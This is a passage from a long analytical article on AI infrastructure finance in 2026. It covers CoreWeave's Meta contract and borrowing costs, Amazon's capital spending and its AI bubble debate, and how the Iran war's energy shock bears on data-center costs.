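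Money in 2032 is also worth less than money now. If shareholders want a return of 12% a year, a plausible assumption for a share this risky, then $0.5 billion to $3.4 billion at the end of 2032 was worth about $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion in April 2026, or between 1% and 8% of the contract. CoreWeave's abnormal gain of about $0.9 billion on 9 April, assuming a beta of 2, is in the middle of this range. A contract like this may not be worth much more to shareholders, so the small rise is no sign that investors doubted it. Anybody who valued it at $4 billion was presumably counting on better terms, further orders, or what the chips could earn after 2032.

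### What interest does

Each $10 billion that CoreWeave borrows costs $600 million a year in interest at 6%, $975 million at 9.75% and $1.6 billion at 16%. At the 16% rate, with $2.1 billion a year left after running costs, CoreWeave would spend three-quarters of that cash on interest in the first year and still owe more than half the loan when the contract ended.

All of these rates are plausible. CoreWeave paid about 6% on the March loan and 9.75% on bonds it sold in April. The effective rate on its first chip-backed loan, from 2023, is 15%. The yields on its bonds rose sharply again in October 2026.

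### Late buildings and old chips

A delay is expensive because CoreWeave owes interest once it draws the loan, but Meta starts paying only when the machines work. In the model, a year's delay adds $600 million of interest and removes a year of revenue, because Meta's commitment still ends in December 2032. If Meta agreed to pay for six full years starting when the capacity was ready, CoreWeave would finish only about $0.4 billion short. The unpublished terms on late delivery could therefore be worth roughly $2 billion.

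Drawing the loan in stages helps because CoreWeave pays only a small fee on undrawn money, but it doesn't help if the chips arrive before the building is ready. Something like this happened in Denton, Texas, where bad weather delayed construction of a data center in 2025, according to *CoreWeave announced $28 billion in deal in 6 days*, a vesperosint newsletter that is very critical of the company. On the last day of that year, CoreWeave's lenders loosened the terms of one of its loans. They postponed a coverage test until October 2027 and allowed CoreWeave, until late October 2026, to repair any breach by putting in new equity. The lenders were apparently willing to wait, but they expected shareholders to cover any shortfall.

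The lifetime of the chips is more disputed. CoreWeave depreciates computing equipment over six years, and used five until 2023. Amazon cut its assumption for servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development, and Nebius, another neocloud, uses four, vesperosint notes. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, puts the real lifetime at two to three years.

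Depreciation changes reported profit a lot but doesn't change the cash, because CoreWeave pays for the chips when it buys them. If CoreWeave had depreciated its chips over four years, its operating loss for 2025 would have been about $1.2 billion instead of $46 million. The Meta contract makes an operating profit of about $0.4 billion a year before interest with six-year depreciation, and loses the same amount with four-year depreciation.

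Meta bears most of the risk that the market price of computing will fall during the contract. Even if Burry is right and the chips are obsolete by 2030, Meta still owes the agreed price through 2032, as long as the machines run and CoreWeave meets its service requirements. If the machines break down, CoreWeave would have to repair or replace them to keep getting paid.

CoreWeave bears the price risk after 2032. Intrator argues in the annual report's shareholder letter that older generations of chips will keep running alongside new ones, and if they do, the model's assumption of zero is too pessimistic. But the old machines will still need power and space. If they rent for half the original price in 2033, revenue falls from $3.5 billion to $1.75 billion while running costs stay near $1.4 billion, so the cash falls from $2.1 billion to $0.35 billion. At about 40% of the original price, revenue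 only covers the running costs.

Rental prices for one generation of chips have already fallen further than that. According to vesperosint, renting an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, cost $8–10 an hour late that year and $2–3 by April 2026. The 2023 prices reflected an extreme shortage, so the drop probably overstates how fast chips normally lose value. Even so, it makes the six-year-old chips look like a speculative asset.

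CoreWeave also can't cut its losses by switching off the old machines, because it will owe rent on many of its buildings long after the first customer has gone. At the end of 2025, its data center and office leases had an average of 11 years left, while its customer contracts averaged about five years. It will need new chips, new loans and new contracts to fill the buildings again.

### The borrowing in April

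CoreWeave arranged three large pieces of financing within about two weeks of the Meta deal.

| Financing | First planned | Final size | Interest | What secures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed-draw term loan, signed 30 March | | up to $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed | Equipment and customer contract |
| Senior notes due 2031 | $1.25 billion | $1.75 billion | 9.75% | Nothing |
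| Convertible notes due 2032 | $3 billion | $4 billion, including the buyers' option | 1.75% | Nothing |

(SOFR is a benchmark interest rate for dollar loans, based on what banks and funds pay to borrow overnight.)

The loan probably doesn't fund the April order. CoreWeave signed it the day before Meta signed the order, and said it was for delivering "previously contracted" services. So when investors heard about the $21 billion deal, CoreWeave hadn't yet announced a loan for it, and nobody outside the company could be sure what interest rate CoreWeave would pay.

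Moody's rated the loan A3, and DBRS, another rating agency, rated it A (low). Both ratings are investment grade, meaning the agencies think default is fairly unlikely. CoreWeave said it was the first loan of its kind to receive an investment-grade rating. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) described the rating as a sign that lenders were starting to treat AI infrastructure like a power plant with a long-term buyer for its electricity. The comparison is reasonable for revenue, but GPUs may not stay useful as long as a power plant, which is usually still useful after six years.

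CoreWeave planned to use the money from the two note offerings for general corporate purposes, which could include repaying other debt, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 9 April. About a week later it sold another $1 billion of the 9.75% notes at 102% of face value (Latham & Watkins, *Latham Advises on CoreWeave’s US$1 Billion Senior Notes Offering*, 2026). At that price the notes yield about 9.3% if held to maturity, so investors had become slightly more willing to lend.

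The 1.75% interest rate on the convertible notes understates their cost. Investors who could have earned 9.75% on CoreWeave's ordinary notes accepted eight percentage points less, or $320 million a year on $4 billion, in return for the right to take shares instead of repayment. Shareholders bear the cost of that right if the share price rises far enough. For example, the convertible notes CoreWeave sold in December 2025 can turn into about 24 million shares, or 4.6% of the company, at $107.80 each, before any offset from capped calls.

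### Why a contract with Meta makes a loan cheaper

CoreWeave pays about 6% on the March loan and 9.75% on its senior notes, even though the March lenders have given up most of their claim on CoreWeave itself. The borrower is a separate subsidiary, and CoreWeave guarantees its debt only against specified "bad acts", according to the company's filing on the loan. If the subsidiary runs out of money, the lenders ordinarily can't pursue CoreWeave for what they are still owed.

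The lenders accept this because they have first claim on substantially all of the subsidiary's assets and get paid from Meta's money before it reaches CoreWeave. Their main risk is that Meta won't pay, and Meta earns over $200 billion a year. They also don't have to believe that the chips will stay useful for six years. The formula for the fixed rate uses an average loan life of 3.14 years, which suggests that lenders expect to get much of their money back while the chips are still fairly new. Problems with the main customer contract can also put the loan in default, so lenders could step in early.

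Holders of the senior notes have none of this. If CoreWeave failed, the secured lenders would take the equipment and the contracts, and noteholders would share what remained with other unsecured creditors. Noteholders are lending to CoreWeave as a whole, so they are exposed to the risks from its long leases, construction delays and need to keep raising money.

A loan in May shows how much CoreWeave's borrowing terms depend on the customer. CoreWeave borrowed to serve two large customers without investment-grade ratings and paid SOFR plus 4.50%, according to its release *CoreWeave Closes $3.1 Billion Loan Facility*. That is twice the margin on the Meta-backed loan, and the difference would cost $225 million a year on $10 billion. The lenders also wanted cash to cover debt payments at least 1.35 times instead of 1.15 times, according to the filing published by Boardroom Alpha.

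In August CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion, this time with a full guarantee from the parent. Moody's still rated the loan Ba2, below investment grade, and CoreWeave again paid a wider margin than in March, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Lenders evidently put less value on CoreWeave's promise than on Meta's. The customer contracts behind earlier loans also lasted at least as long as the debt, but that was not true of the August loan, as Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) explains. Lenders therefore took on some of the risk of having to rent out aging chips again.

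### One or two percentage points

Luke Yang, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Estrada that an increase of one or two percentage points in the overall interest burden "can completely break the business model" of companies with this much debt. Under the main assumptions of the model above, the contract makes a little money at 6% interest, breaks even at 7% and loses money at 8%, which supports Yang's claim. If CoreWeave borrowed 80% of the equipment cost at 6% and the rest at 9.75%, it would pay 6.75% on average, and almost nothing would be left for shareholders.

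With running costs at 28% of revenue, however, the contract breaks even at about 13%, and two extra points would reduce its profit without eliminating it. So Yang's warning is too strong unless CoreWeave's overheads grow in line with its revenue.

CoreWeave's cash running costs rose from 36% of revenue to 41% in 2025, even though revenue more than doubled. Some of the rise may be temporary, since a company growing this fast pays rent on buildings that don't yet earn much. Optimists expect overheads to grow more slowly than revenue, which is reasonable in principle. As CoreWeave gets bigger, it can spread its engineers, software and head office over more contracts, and each new one would then cost closer to 28% of its revenue than 40%. Bearish analysts worried in November 2025 that the company's commitments, including $34 billion of leases that had yet to start, could overwhelm it (Fortune,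 2025). By the end of the year those leases had grown to $38.5 billion.

The argument about credit has better evidence. CoreWeave says it cut its average cost of debt by more than three percentage points in 2025, saving about $700 million a year, and expects further reductions as it grows and finds new kinds of lenders. The effective rates on its loans fell from 15% to 10% to 9%, and then to near 6% on the March loan. In the model, cutting the rate from 9% to 6% turns a shortfall of $1.0 billion into a surplus of $0.5 billion. Yang also sees creditors becoming more comfortable with neoclouds, and expects more neoclouds to get investment-grade loans against contracts with strong customers. Morningstar kept its estimate of CoreWeave's fair value at $97 a share, between the closing prices on 9 and 10 April.

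But most of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from Meta's credit rather than CoreWeave's. CoreWeave paid 9.25% on the senior notes it sold in May 2025, 9.00% in July 2025 and 9.75% in April 2026. The margin on its May 2026 loan was also higher than the 4.00% and 4.25% on the two loans it signed in 2025. General market conditions may explain some of that. Still, if scale alone were making CoreWeave a safer borrower, the rate on its unsecured debt should fall first, and that rate rose between July 2025 and April 2026 while CoreWeave added tens of billions of dollars of orders.

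## Why did investors fear an AI spending bubble, and how did Amazon's chief executive answer?

Meta's order, at about $3.5 billion a year, is small next to the hyperscalers' own spending. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned about $635 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $383 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in 2019. Amazon alone planned about $200 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended that plan at length in an annual letter to shareholders published the day CoreWeave announced the Meta deal. Semafor covered the deal and the letter together, as signs that American technology companies were pressing on despite fears of a bubble and a warning from S&P Global about energy costs.

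### What the word "bubble" meant

Investors who talked about a bubble in spring 2026 mostly meant that spending had grown far beyond revenue. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and one of the largest buyers of computing power, spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Companies like Amazon were building data centers for customers that spent more than they took in.

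They also worried about cash. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus capex. Amazon (2026) reported in its fourth-quarter results that its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, even though its operating cash flow rose 20% to $139.5 billion. If operating cash flow grew another 20% in 2026, to about $167 billion, the planned capex of $200 billion would leave Amazon about $33 billion short.

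Prices were also high. The day before the letter, Amazon's shares traded at about 31 times its 2025 earnings per share, so buyers were counting on profits to grow a lot. OpenAI's funding round in February valued it at $730 billion before the new money, or 56 times its 2025 revenue.

Investors who pay too much for AI or build too early can lose money even if everyone ends up using it.

Amazon's shareholders were already nervous. When the company announced the $200 billion plan in early February, its shares fell as much as 10% in after-hours trading, according to Quartz (2026). They still hadn't fully recovered by 9 April, according to The Daily Upside's *In CapEx Manifesto, Amazon CEO Defends Billions in AI Investments*. The article summed up Jassy's message as "What bubble?" and added that of course he had to say that.

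Analysts had been arguing for months about whether signed contracts ruled out a bubble. In late 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen cited AWS's $200 billion backlog and its first big OpenAI contract as evidence of momentum, and Bernstein, a research firm, argued that only a shortage of data centers was holding back Microsoft's revenue. But D.A. Davidson, another investment bank, concluded that OpenAI accounted for most of the jump in the software company Oracle's backlog, and cut its target for Oracle's share price to $200, according to Particle.news' *Analysts Rally Behind AI Leaders as Backlogs Swell and Competition Intensifies*. Michael Burry objected to companies' accounting, which he thinks overstates profits by assuming that chips last longer than they do.

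### Revenue and shortages

Jassy wrote that he had followed the debate over whether AI was overhyped, whether it was a bubble, and whether its margins and returns would be attractive. He was convinced that, at least for Amazon, "the answers are no, no, and yes." Amazon published this part of the letter on its website as a list of points Jassy considered hard to dispute.

Jassy started with how quickly people had taken up AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and had more than 900 million weekly users by April, and the annual revenue rates of OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly approaching $30 billion each. He compared AI with electricity, which took 40 years to transform factories and homes, and thought AI was moving ten times faster. This is a good answer to people who think AI is a fad, but a weaker one to those who expect AI to succeed and its investors to overpay, because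 the usefulness of electricity doesn't show whether the people who financed the early power stations got a good return.

The most important new figure was the AI revenue of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, which was running at more than $15 billion a year in the first quarter of 2026. GeekWire noted that Amazon had never published such a figure before. Jassy compared it with AWS's revenue three years after its launch, which was $58 million a year, or about one 260th as much.

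That comparison leaves out the cost. AWS was a small experiment when it earned $58 million, and Amazon was spending far less than $200 billion a year on it. Suppose that two-thirds of the $200 billion goes on chips and servers that last six years, and one-third on buildings that last 30. (Jassy gave those lifetimes but not the split.) Depreciation on that year's spending would then be about $24 billion a year, well above the $15 billion of AI revenue, and Amazon would still have to pay for electricity and staff.

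This comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, since part of the capex is for warehouses, satellites and ordinary cloud services, and equipment bought in 2026 will mostly earn revenue later. But Jassy didn't give the figures needed for a fair comparison. He didn't define AI revenue, state the profit on it, or disclose how much came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their share probably matters a lot. AWS's profit margin improved in the first quarter mainly because of spending on Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*.

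Jassy also argued that AWS was selling capacity as fast as it could install it. AWS had added 3.9 gigawatts of power in 2025 and expected to double its total by the end of 2027, but it still had to turn business away. Two large customers had asked to buy all of its 2026 capacity on Graviton, a chip Amazon designs. Amazon refused because other customers needed some.

The Graviton story is striking but only indirectly about AI. Graviton is a general-purpose processor, not one of the specialized chips that do most AI computation, though AI agents do need ordinary processors for part of their work. Shortages can also overstate demand, because customers who fear one have a reason to reserve more than they need. And a full data center shows that customers want computing at the current price, but that price may not cover the cost of the building.

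So far, though, Jassy has been right, and AWS has not had a glut of capacity. In July he told investors that Amazon would be short of capacity through 2026 and probably 2027, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. By late October customers had booked its capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon earnings preview*.

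### Why fast growth uses up cash

Jassy attributed the pressure on free cash flow to timing. AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. The chips, servers and networking gear then last five or six years, and the buildings 30 or more. While spending grows much faster than revenue, free cash flow suffers, even if every data center proves a good investment. Jassy added that AWS had been through such a cycle before and had liked the results.

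A small example shows that he's right about the arithmetic. A hypothetical company's projects each cost $100 and then bring in $25 a year for six years, starting the year after the money is spent. Each project returns $150 in total, or about 13% a year. The company has long spent $100 a year, so six older projects are always bringing in money, which leaves $50 a year of free cash flow. Then it raises its spending by about 40% a year for three years and holds it there.

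| Year | Capex | Cash coming in | Free cash flow | Free cash flow if the new projects are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | +50 | +50 |
| 1 | 140 | 150 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | 200 | 160 | −40 | −54 |
| 3 | 280 | 185 | −95 | −129 |
| 4 | 280 | 230 | −50 | −112 |
| 5 | 280 | 275 | −5 | −95 |
| 6 | 280 | 320 | +40 | −78 |
| 7 | 280 | 365 | +85 | −61 |

The company loses cash for four years in a row although all its projects are profitable. By year 7 its free cash flow is higher than when it started, and it continues rising to $140 in year 9.

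The last column shows the same company if every project from year 1 onward brought in only $15 a year, and so never earned back its cost. An outsider would have trouble telling the two companies apart in years 1 and 2, and the difference becomes obvious only after spending stops growing. So although Jassy's explanation is correct, neither it nor falling free cash flow shows whether Amazon is wasting its money.

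The return in this example also depends heavily on how long the chips last. If the equipment lasts five years instead of six, the return drops from 13% a year to about 8%. At four years the company only gets its money back, and at Burry's estimate of two to three years it loses a quarter or more of its money. Buildings help somewhat because they can house several generations of chips, but Amazon has to pay for each generation.

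The earlier cycle is some evidence that Amazon's managers know how to run one, but it was much smaller, and AWS built up its customer base gradually.

### Amazon's own chips

Most AI companies buy their chips from Nvidia at high prices. Amazon also designs its own AI chip, Trainium, and Jassy expected it to save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" at scale. He also expected it to add several percentage points to the operating margin on inference, compared with using other companies' chips. He wrote that Trainium2 offered about 30% better performance for its price than comparable GPUs and had largely sold out. Customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3 and a good part of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from general availability.

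This is probably Amazon's best reason to expect higher returns than a company like CoreWeave, which has to buy from Nvidia. If Amazon can provide the same computing with $70 of equipment instead of $100, it can survive a much larger fall in rental prices. But Jassy didn't say when "at scale" would be or how he calculated the savings, and Nvidia's chips are improving too.

The letter also put revenue from Amazon's custom chips at over $20 billion a year, but this includes Graviton and a networking chip called Nitro as well as Trainium. It must also overlap with the $15 billion of AI revenue, because customers who rent Trainium are buying AI computing, so the two figures can't be added together. The $50 billion a year that the chip business would earn on its own is hypothetical, since most of the sales would be from Amazon to itself.

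The savings didn't reduce Amazon's total spending either. In July Amazon raised its 2026 capex forecast by $20 billion, to $220 billion, because memory had become more expensive. Amazon buys memory chips from other companies, so designing its own processors gives it little protection from those price increases.

### How solid were the customer commitments?

Jassy's strongest argument was that customers had already promised to pay. He wrote that Amazon wasn't spending $200 billion "on a hunch" and had customer commitments for "a substantial portion" of AWS's 2026 capital spending, much of which would start earning revenue in 2027 and 2028. He gave one example, OpenAI's commitment of over $100 billion, and mentioned several other agreements that Amazon had signed but not announced, or was still negotiating.

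Jassy's phrase "a substantial portion" could mean 40% or 90%. He also didn't disclose how much of the $200 billion was for AWS, so readers can't convert the phrase into a dollar amount. Amazon's risk also depends on how long the commitments last and whether they cover its full costs or only guarantee some use of the equipment. If a customer signs a three-year contract for a chip that lasts six years, Amazon bears the risk for the remaining three.

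OpenAI's contract shows how easy it is to misread these numbers. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it was expanding an existing $38 billion agreement with AWS by $100 billion over eight years and would use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The $100 billion averages $12.5 billion a year, and Amazon has to use it to pay for electricity and operations as well as equipment. In the rough model of CoreWeave's Meta contract, $21 billion of revenue required about $10 billion of equipment. At the same ratio, $100 billion of revenue supports about $48 billion of equipment, or about a quarter of Amazon's capex for one year. Amazon's costs are different, but comparing $100 billion of commitments directly with $200 billion of capex makes the spending look about twice as well covered as it is.

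The commitments were also concentrated. AWS's backlog rose from $244 billion at the end of 2025 to $364 billion at the end of March, according to *Amazon’s $364 billion backlog is the bull case for its AI spending*. If Amazon counted OpenAI's new $100 billion contract in full, that contract accounted for five-sixths of the increase. Including its earlier $38 billion commitment, OpenAI made up as much as 38% of the backlog.

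OpenAI couldn't pay for all this out of its own earnings. An extra $12.5 billion a year is nearly as much as its entire revenue in 2025, when it spent about $21 billion more than it took in. Its revenue was growing fast, and the AWS bill looks more manageable with revenue running near $30 billion a year, but OpenAI had other suppliers to pay too. It needed investors, and one of them was Amazon, which was therefore helping to fund the customer whose commitment it cited as proof of demand. In the February agreement, Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met.

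Those conditions may include an initial public offering (IPO), which would be OpenAI's first sale of shares on the stock market, or reaching an undefined milestone toward AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Tom's Hardware attributed this to reporting by The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, by which time investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on its own equipment, as Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*. This makes OpenAI look healthy, but suppliers such as Amazon own most of the machines and will be left with them if OpenAI can't pay.

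If OpenAI couldn't pay for its machines, Amazon could presumably rent them to another customer while computing is scarce. But OpenAI is most likely to run out of money when investors have turned against AI in general, and other AI companies would then be cutting back too.

Since April, the concentration has shifted from one customer to two. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS from May 2026 through April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the IPO prospectus described in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers total at least $389.9 billion. Amazon has invested in Anthropic too, with about $18 billion already put in and up to $15 billion more promised.

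AWS's backlog reached $578 billion at the end of September. It had grown by $334 billion since December, and contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic could account for about $210 billion, or 63%, of that growth. The same two companies made up more than half of the roughly $2 trillion in backlogs at the major cloud providers, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quotes in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*.

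Bob Evans, who runs the trade site Cloud Wars, thinks people worry too much about hyperscalers relying on a few customers. In *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*, published in August, Evans (2026) accused "professional hand-wringers" of ignoring how many different customers each hyperscaler has, though he granted that OpenAI or Anthropic could in theory collapse. He's right that there are many customers. Amazon's third-quarter release alone names more than 20 organizations with new AWS agreements, including Meta, Verizon and NATO. But if two customers account for half the money, many smaller ones can replace them only slowly.

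### How Amazon's shares reacted

Amazon's shares rose 5.6% to $233.65 on 9 April, their largest one-day gain since 31 October 2025, according to Parameter. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026) suggested that the new data on AWS's AI business might be one reason. The gain added about $135 billion to Amazon's market value, equal to two-thirds of the capital spending Jassy was defending.

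Amazon's gain is hard to dismiss as noise, unlike CoreWeave's that day. It was Amazon's largest daily gain in more than 100 sessions, a period that includes the ceasefire rally on the 8th. Even with a beta of 2, the abnormal return would be almost 4%.

It's less clear which part of the letter investors liked. Most of the argument was familiar. Jassy had already told them in February that every new data center was filling up immediately, and they had sold the shares anyway. The $15 billion figure and the claim that customers had committed to much of the 2026 spending were new, so they are the most likely causes of the rise. The rise brought the price back toward its level before the capital spending announcement, which suggests that investors had become less worried about this plan. It doesn't show that they had stopped worrying about a bubble, since share prices can also rise on good news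 during one.

### Amazon's results since the letter

The table combines figures from Amazon's quarterly releases with the backlog figures given above and those from Gerut. Free cash flow and operating cash flow cover the 12 months to the end of each quarter.

| Quarter | AWS growth from a year earlier | AWS backlog | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Capex forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
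| Q4 2025 | 24% | $244 billion | $139.5 billion | $11.2 billion | $200 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 28% | $364 billion | $148.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $200 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 37% | $496 billion | $161.4 billion | −$7.6 billion | $220 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 39% | $578 billion | $168.3 billion | −$42.4 billion | $220 billion |

Jassy predicted fast growth and weak cash flow, and Amazon has since had both. In the third quarter, AWS grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Amazon reported in July that AWS's AI revenue had passed an annual rate of $25 billion in the second quarter, up from $15 billion one quarter earlier. That was more than most skeptics would have predicted in April, and it makes it hard to argue that AWS was building data centers for customers who did not exist.

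Amazon's cash went out even faster. *Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company spent $77.3 billion on capex in the third quarter, when analysts had expected $58.7 billion. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives $75.9 billion, presumably after subtracting what Amazon received from selling equipment and from incentives. On that measure, Amazon had spent about $172 billion by the end of September. It may well exceed its forecast of $220 billion, because keeping to it would mean cutting spending to about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, more than a third less than in the third.

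Amazon has been borrowing to cover the gap. It raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, compared with less than $1 billion in the same period of 2025. With operating cash flow of $168 billion a year, it can afford that for some time, but in 2024 it paid for its investments from its own cash and had $38 billion left over.

Amazon's net income is not much help in judging the investment. The company earned $62.6 billion in the second quarter, but that included $53.4 billion of pretax non-operating income, mainly from a rise in the value of its stake in Anthropic. If AI companies lost value, these gains would turn into losses, possibly just as Amazon's data centers became harder to fill.

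AWS's operating income is better evidence. Amazon reported in October that it rose from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion a year later. That is an increase of about $26 billion at an annual rate. Amazon's capex was about $116 billion in the 12 months before that rise and $211 billion in the 12 months during it. If the earlier spending produced all of the increase, the return was 22% a year before tax, which is excellent. If one also counts the later spending, some of which was already earning revenue, the return falls to 8%. Both figures are crude, because they include the cost of warehouses and assume that the chips last as long as Amazon's accounts allow. Still, neither looks disastrous, and the true return on the AWS part of the spending is probably between the two.

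Investors changed their minds about Amazon's spending more than once. In February they sold the shares when Amazon announced $200 billion of capital spending. In July the shares rose more than 9% after hours on the day Amazon raised that figure to $220 billion, because AWS was growing so quickly. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), in *Amazon postQ*, thought the July results strengthened the case for AWS but also drew attention to the growing cost of the build-out. In October AWS grew faster still, but the shares fell about 7% after hours. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, attributed the fall partly to the amount of cash Amazon was using up. Revenue, earnings per share and advertising sales had also missed forecasts, and the shares of many AI companies were falling that autumn.

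Herrera reported that the four big spenders' total had kept growing, to more than $700 billion for 2026. Wheatley saw hints of a peak in late October, when Microsoft trimmed its annual capex forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion and Alphabet left its own at $195–205 billion. Jassy, however, told analysts that Amazon would spend meaningfully more in 2027. He projected that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise its annual revenue rate from $184 billion to about $360 billion by autumn 2028. If capex is still rising in 2027, Amazon will be around year 2 or 3 of the worked example, when good and bad projects both produce negative free cash flow.

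## Could the energy shock from the Iran war have cut AI spending?

The energy warning that Semafor mentioned alongside the Meta deal and Jassy's letter came from Melissa Otto, head of research at the financial data business S&P Global Visible Alpha. At the end of March, she said persistently high oil prices could force technology companies to revise their spending plans in the first half of 2026. That could bring a "really meaningful correction in all equity markets", as Swift (2026) reported in *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test*.

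Otto worried about the cost of powering data centers and about economic growth, since expensive energy hurts consumers and companies in general. Other analysts also cited helium shortages, attacks on data centers in the Gulf, a loss of Gulf investment and higher interest rates. These risks need separate tests because some of them depend very little on the price of oil.

### The war and the price of oil

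The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Shipping then mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG). Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $73 a barrel just before the war, according to Axios' *Oil prices plunge following U.S.-Iran ceasefire* (2026). Oil prices rose more than 50% in March, the steepest monthly rise in history, according to Reuters' *Oil Slides Below $100 After Trump Announces Two-Week Ceasefire* (2026). Brent ended 7 April near $109.

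That evening, US time, President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on condition that Iran reopen the strait. Brent fell 13.3% on 8 April, to $94.75, and the relief lifted Meta's and CoreWeave's shares that day. On the 9th, when CoreWeave announced its deal, Brent rose slightly to just below $96. Few ships were getting through the strait, and attacks had cut Saudi Arabia's production capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Oil Rises in Choppy Session as Saudi Supplies Hit By Attacks* (2026).

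The ceasefire reopened the strait only briefly, if at all. By 20 April it was effectively closed again and the US was running its own blockade, according to S&P Global's *Oil prices rise on US-Iran Hormuz standoff ahead of ceasefire expiry* (2026). A memorandum between the two governments calmed the oil market for part of June, until that truce collapsed too (Duprey, 2026, *Will the Collapse of the U.S.-Iran Truce Force the Fed to Raise*). Brent passed $100 a barrel again on 9 September, during what Somasekhar called the biggest wave of attacks on shipping since the war began (2026, *Brent crude oil rises above $100 a barrel*).

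Shipping recovered gradually. The Gulf's crude exports were almost back to normal in October, then slipped in November to about 13 million barrels a day, roughly 80% of the prewar level, according to Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026). About two-thirds of the oil passes through the strait in a lane that US forces protect. Tankers cross at night with their location systems switched off. Brent closed at $95.43 on 2 December, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026).

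Otto's condition was therefore met. Oil stayed expensive for the rest of the year, which makes 2026 a fairly good test of her warning.

### Electricity for data centers

Power companies burn very little oil. The fuel that matters for data centers is natural gas, and its price moved differently in different parts of the world. The research group Epoch AI examined this the day after the Meta announcement. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) reported that gas prices had risen about 70% in Europe and Asia but had stayed stable in the US, where most AI data centers are. The US produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at capacity before the war. European and Asian buyers therefore couldn't bid for more American gas and push up its price. (The author warned that the analysis rested on fairly quick research and that oil and gas were not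 their field.)

Others expected this protection to fail. In March, Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) predicted that Europe and Asia would need American gas to replace lost LNG, which would raise US energy prices. The entrepreneur Tony Pan made the same argument in *What war in the Middle East means for AI*. The table compares forecasts by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) before and after the shock, using figures from the February and October editions of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

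| | 2025 | 2026, as forecast in February | 2026, as forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent crude, per barrel | $69 | $58 | $96 |
| US natural gas, per million British thermal units | $3.53 | $4.31 | $3.48 |
| US LNG exports, billion cubic feet a day | 15 | 16 | 18 |

Exports grew faster than the EIA had expected, so the terminals can't have limited them quite as firmly as Epoch AI assumed. American gas was still about a fifth cheaper than the prewar forecast, while oil was two-thirds more expensive. In November the EIA cut its gas price forecasts again because of mild weather, to an average of $2.87 for the winter, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026). The war is unlikely to have raised power bills for American data centers, though they may face higher bills for other reasons, such as a crowded local grid.

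Electricity is also a small part of the cost of owning an AI chip. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1,000 a year for the electricity used by one Nvidia H100, which rents for over $15,000 a year. Semafor wrote that energy makes up half of a data center's operating costs, but operating costs generally exclude the chips and the building.

A small cost can still matter to a company with thin margins. At Epoch AI's ratio, CoreWeave would spend about $230 million of Meta's $3.5 billion a year on power. A 70% rise in the price of power would add $160 million a year, or nearly 5% of the revenue. In the simplified model of the contract, that would turn a $0.5 billion surplus at the end of 2032 into a $0.7 billion shortfall, unless CoreWeave could pass the increase on to Meta.

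CoreWeave would keep the machines running even then, because Meta's payments would still be far larger than the power bill. But it probably would not have signed the contract if it had foreseen the increase. Epoch AI similarly thought that existing data centers in Europe and Asia would stay open, but that a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some planned ones from being built.

### Chip factories and helium

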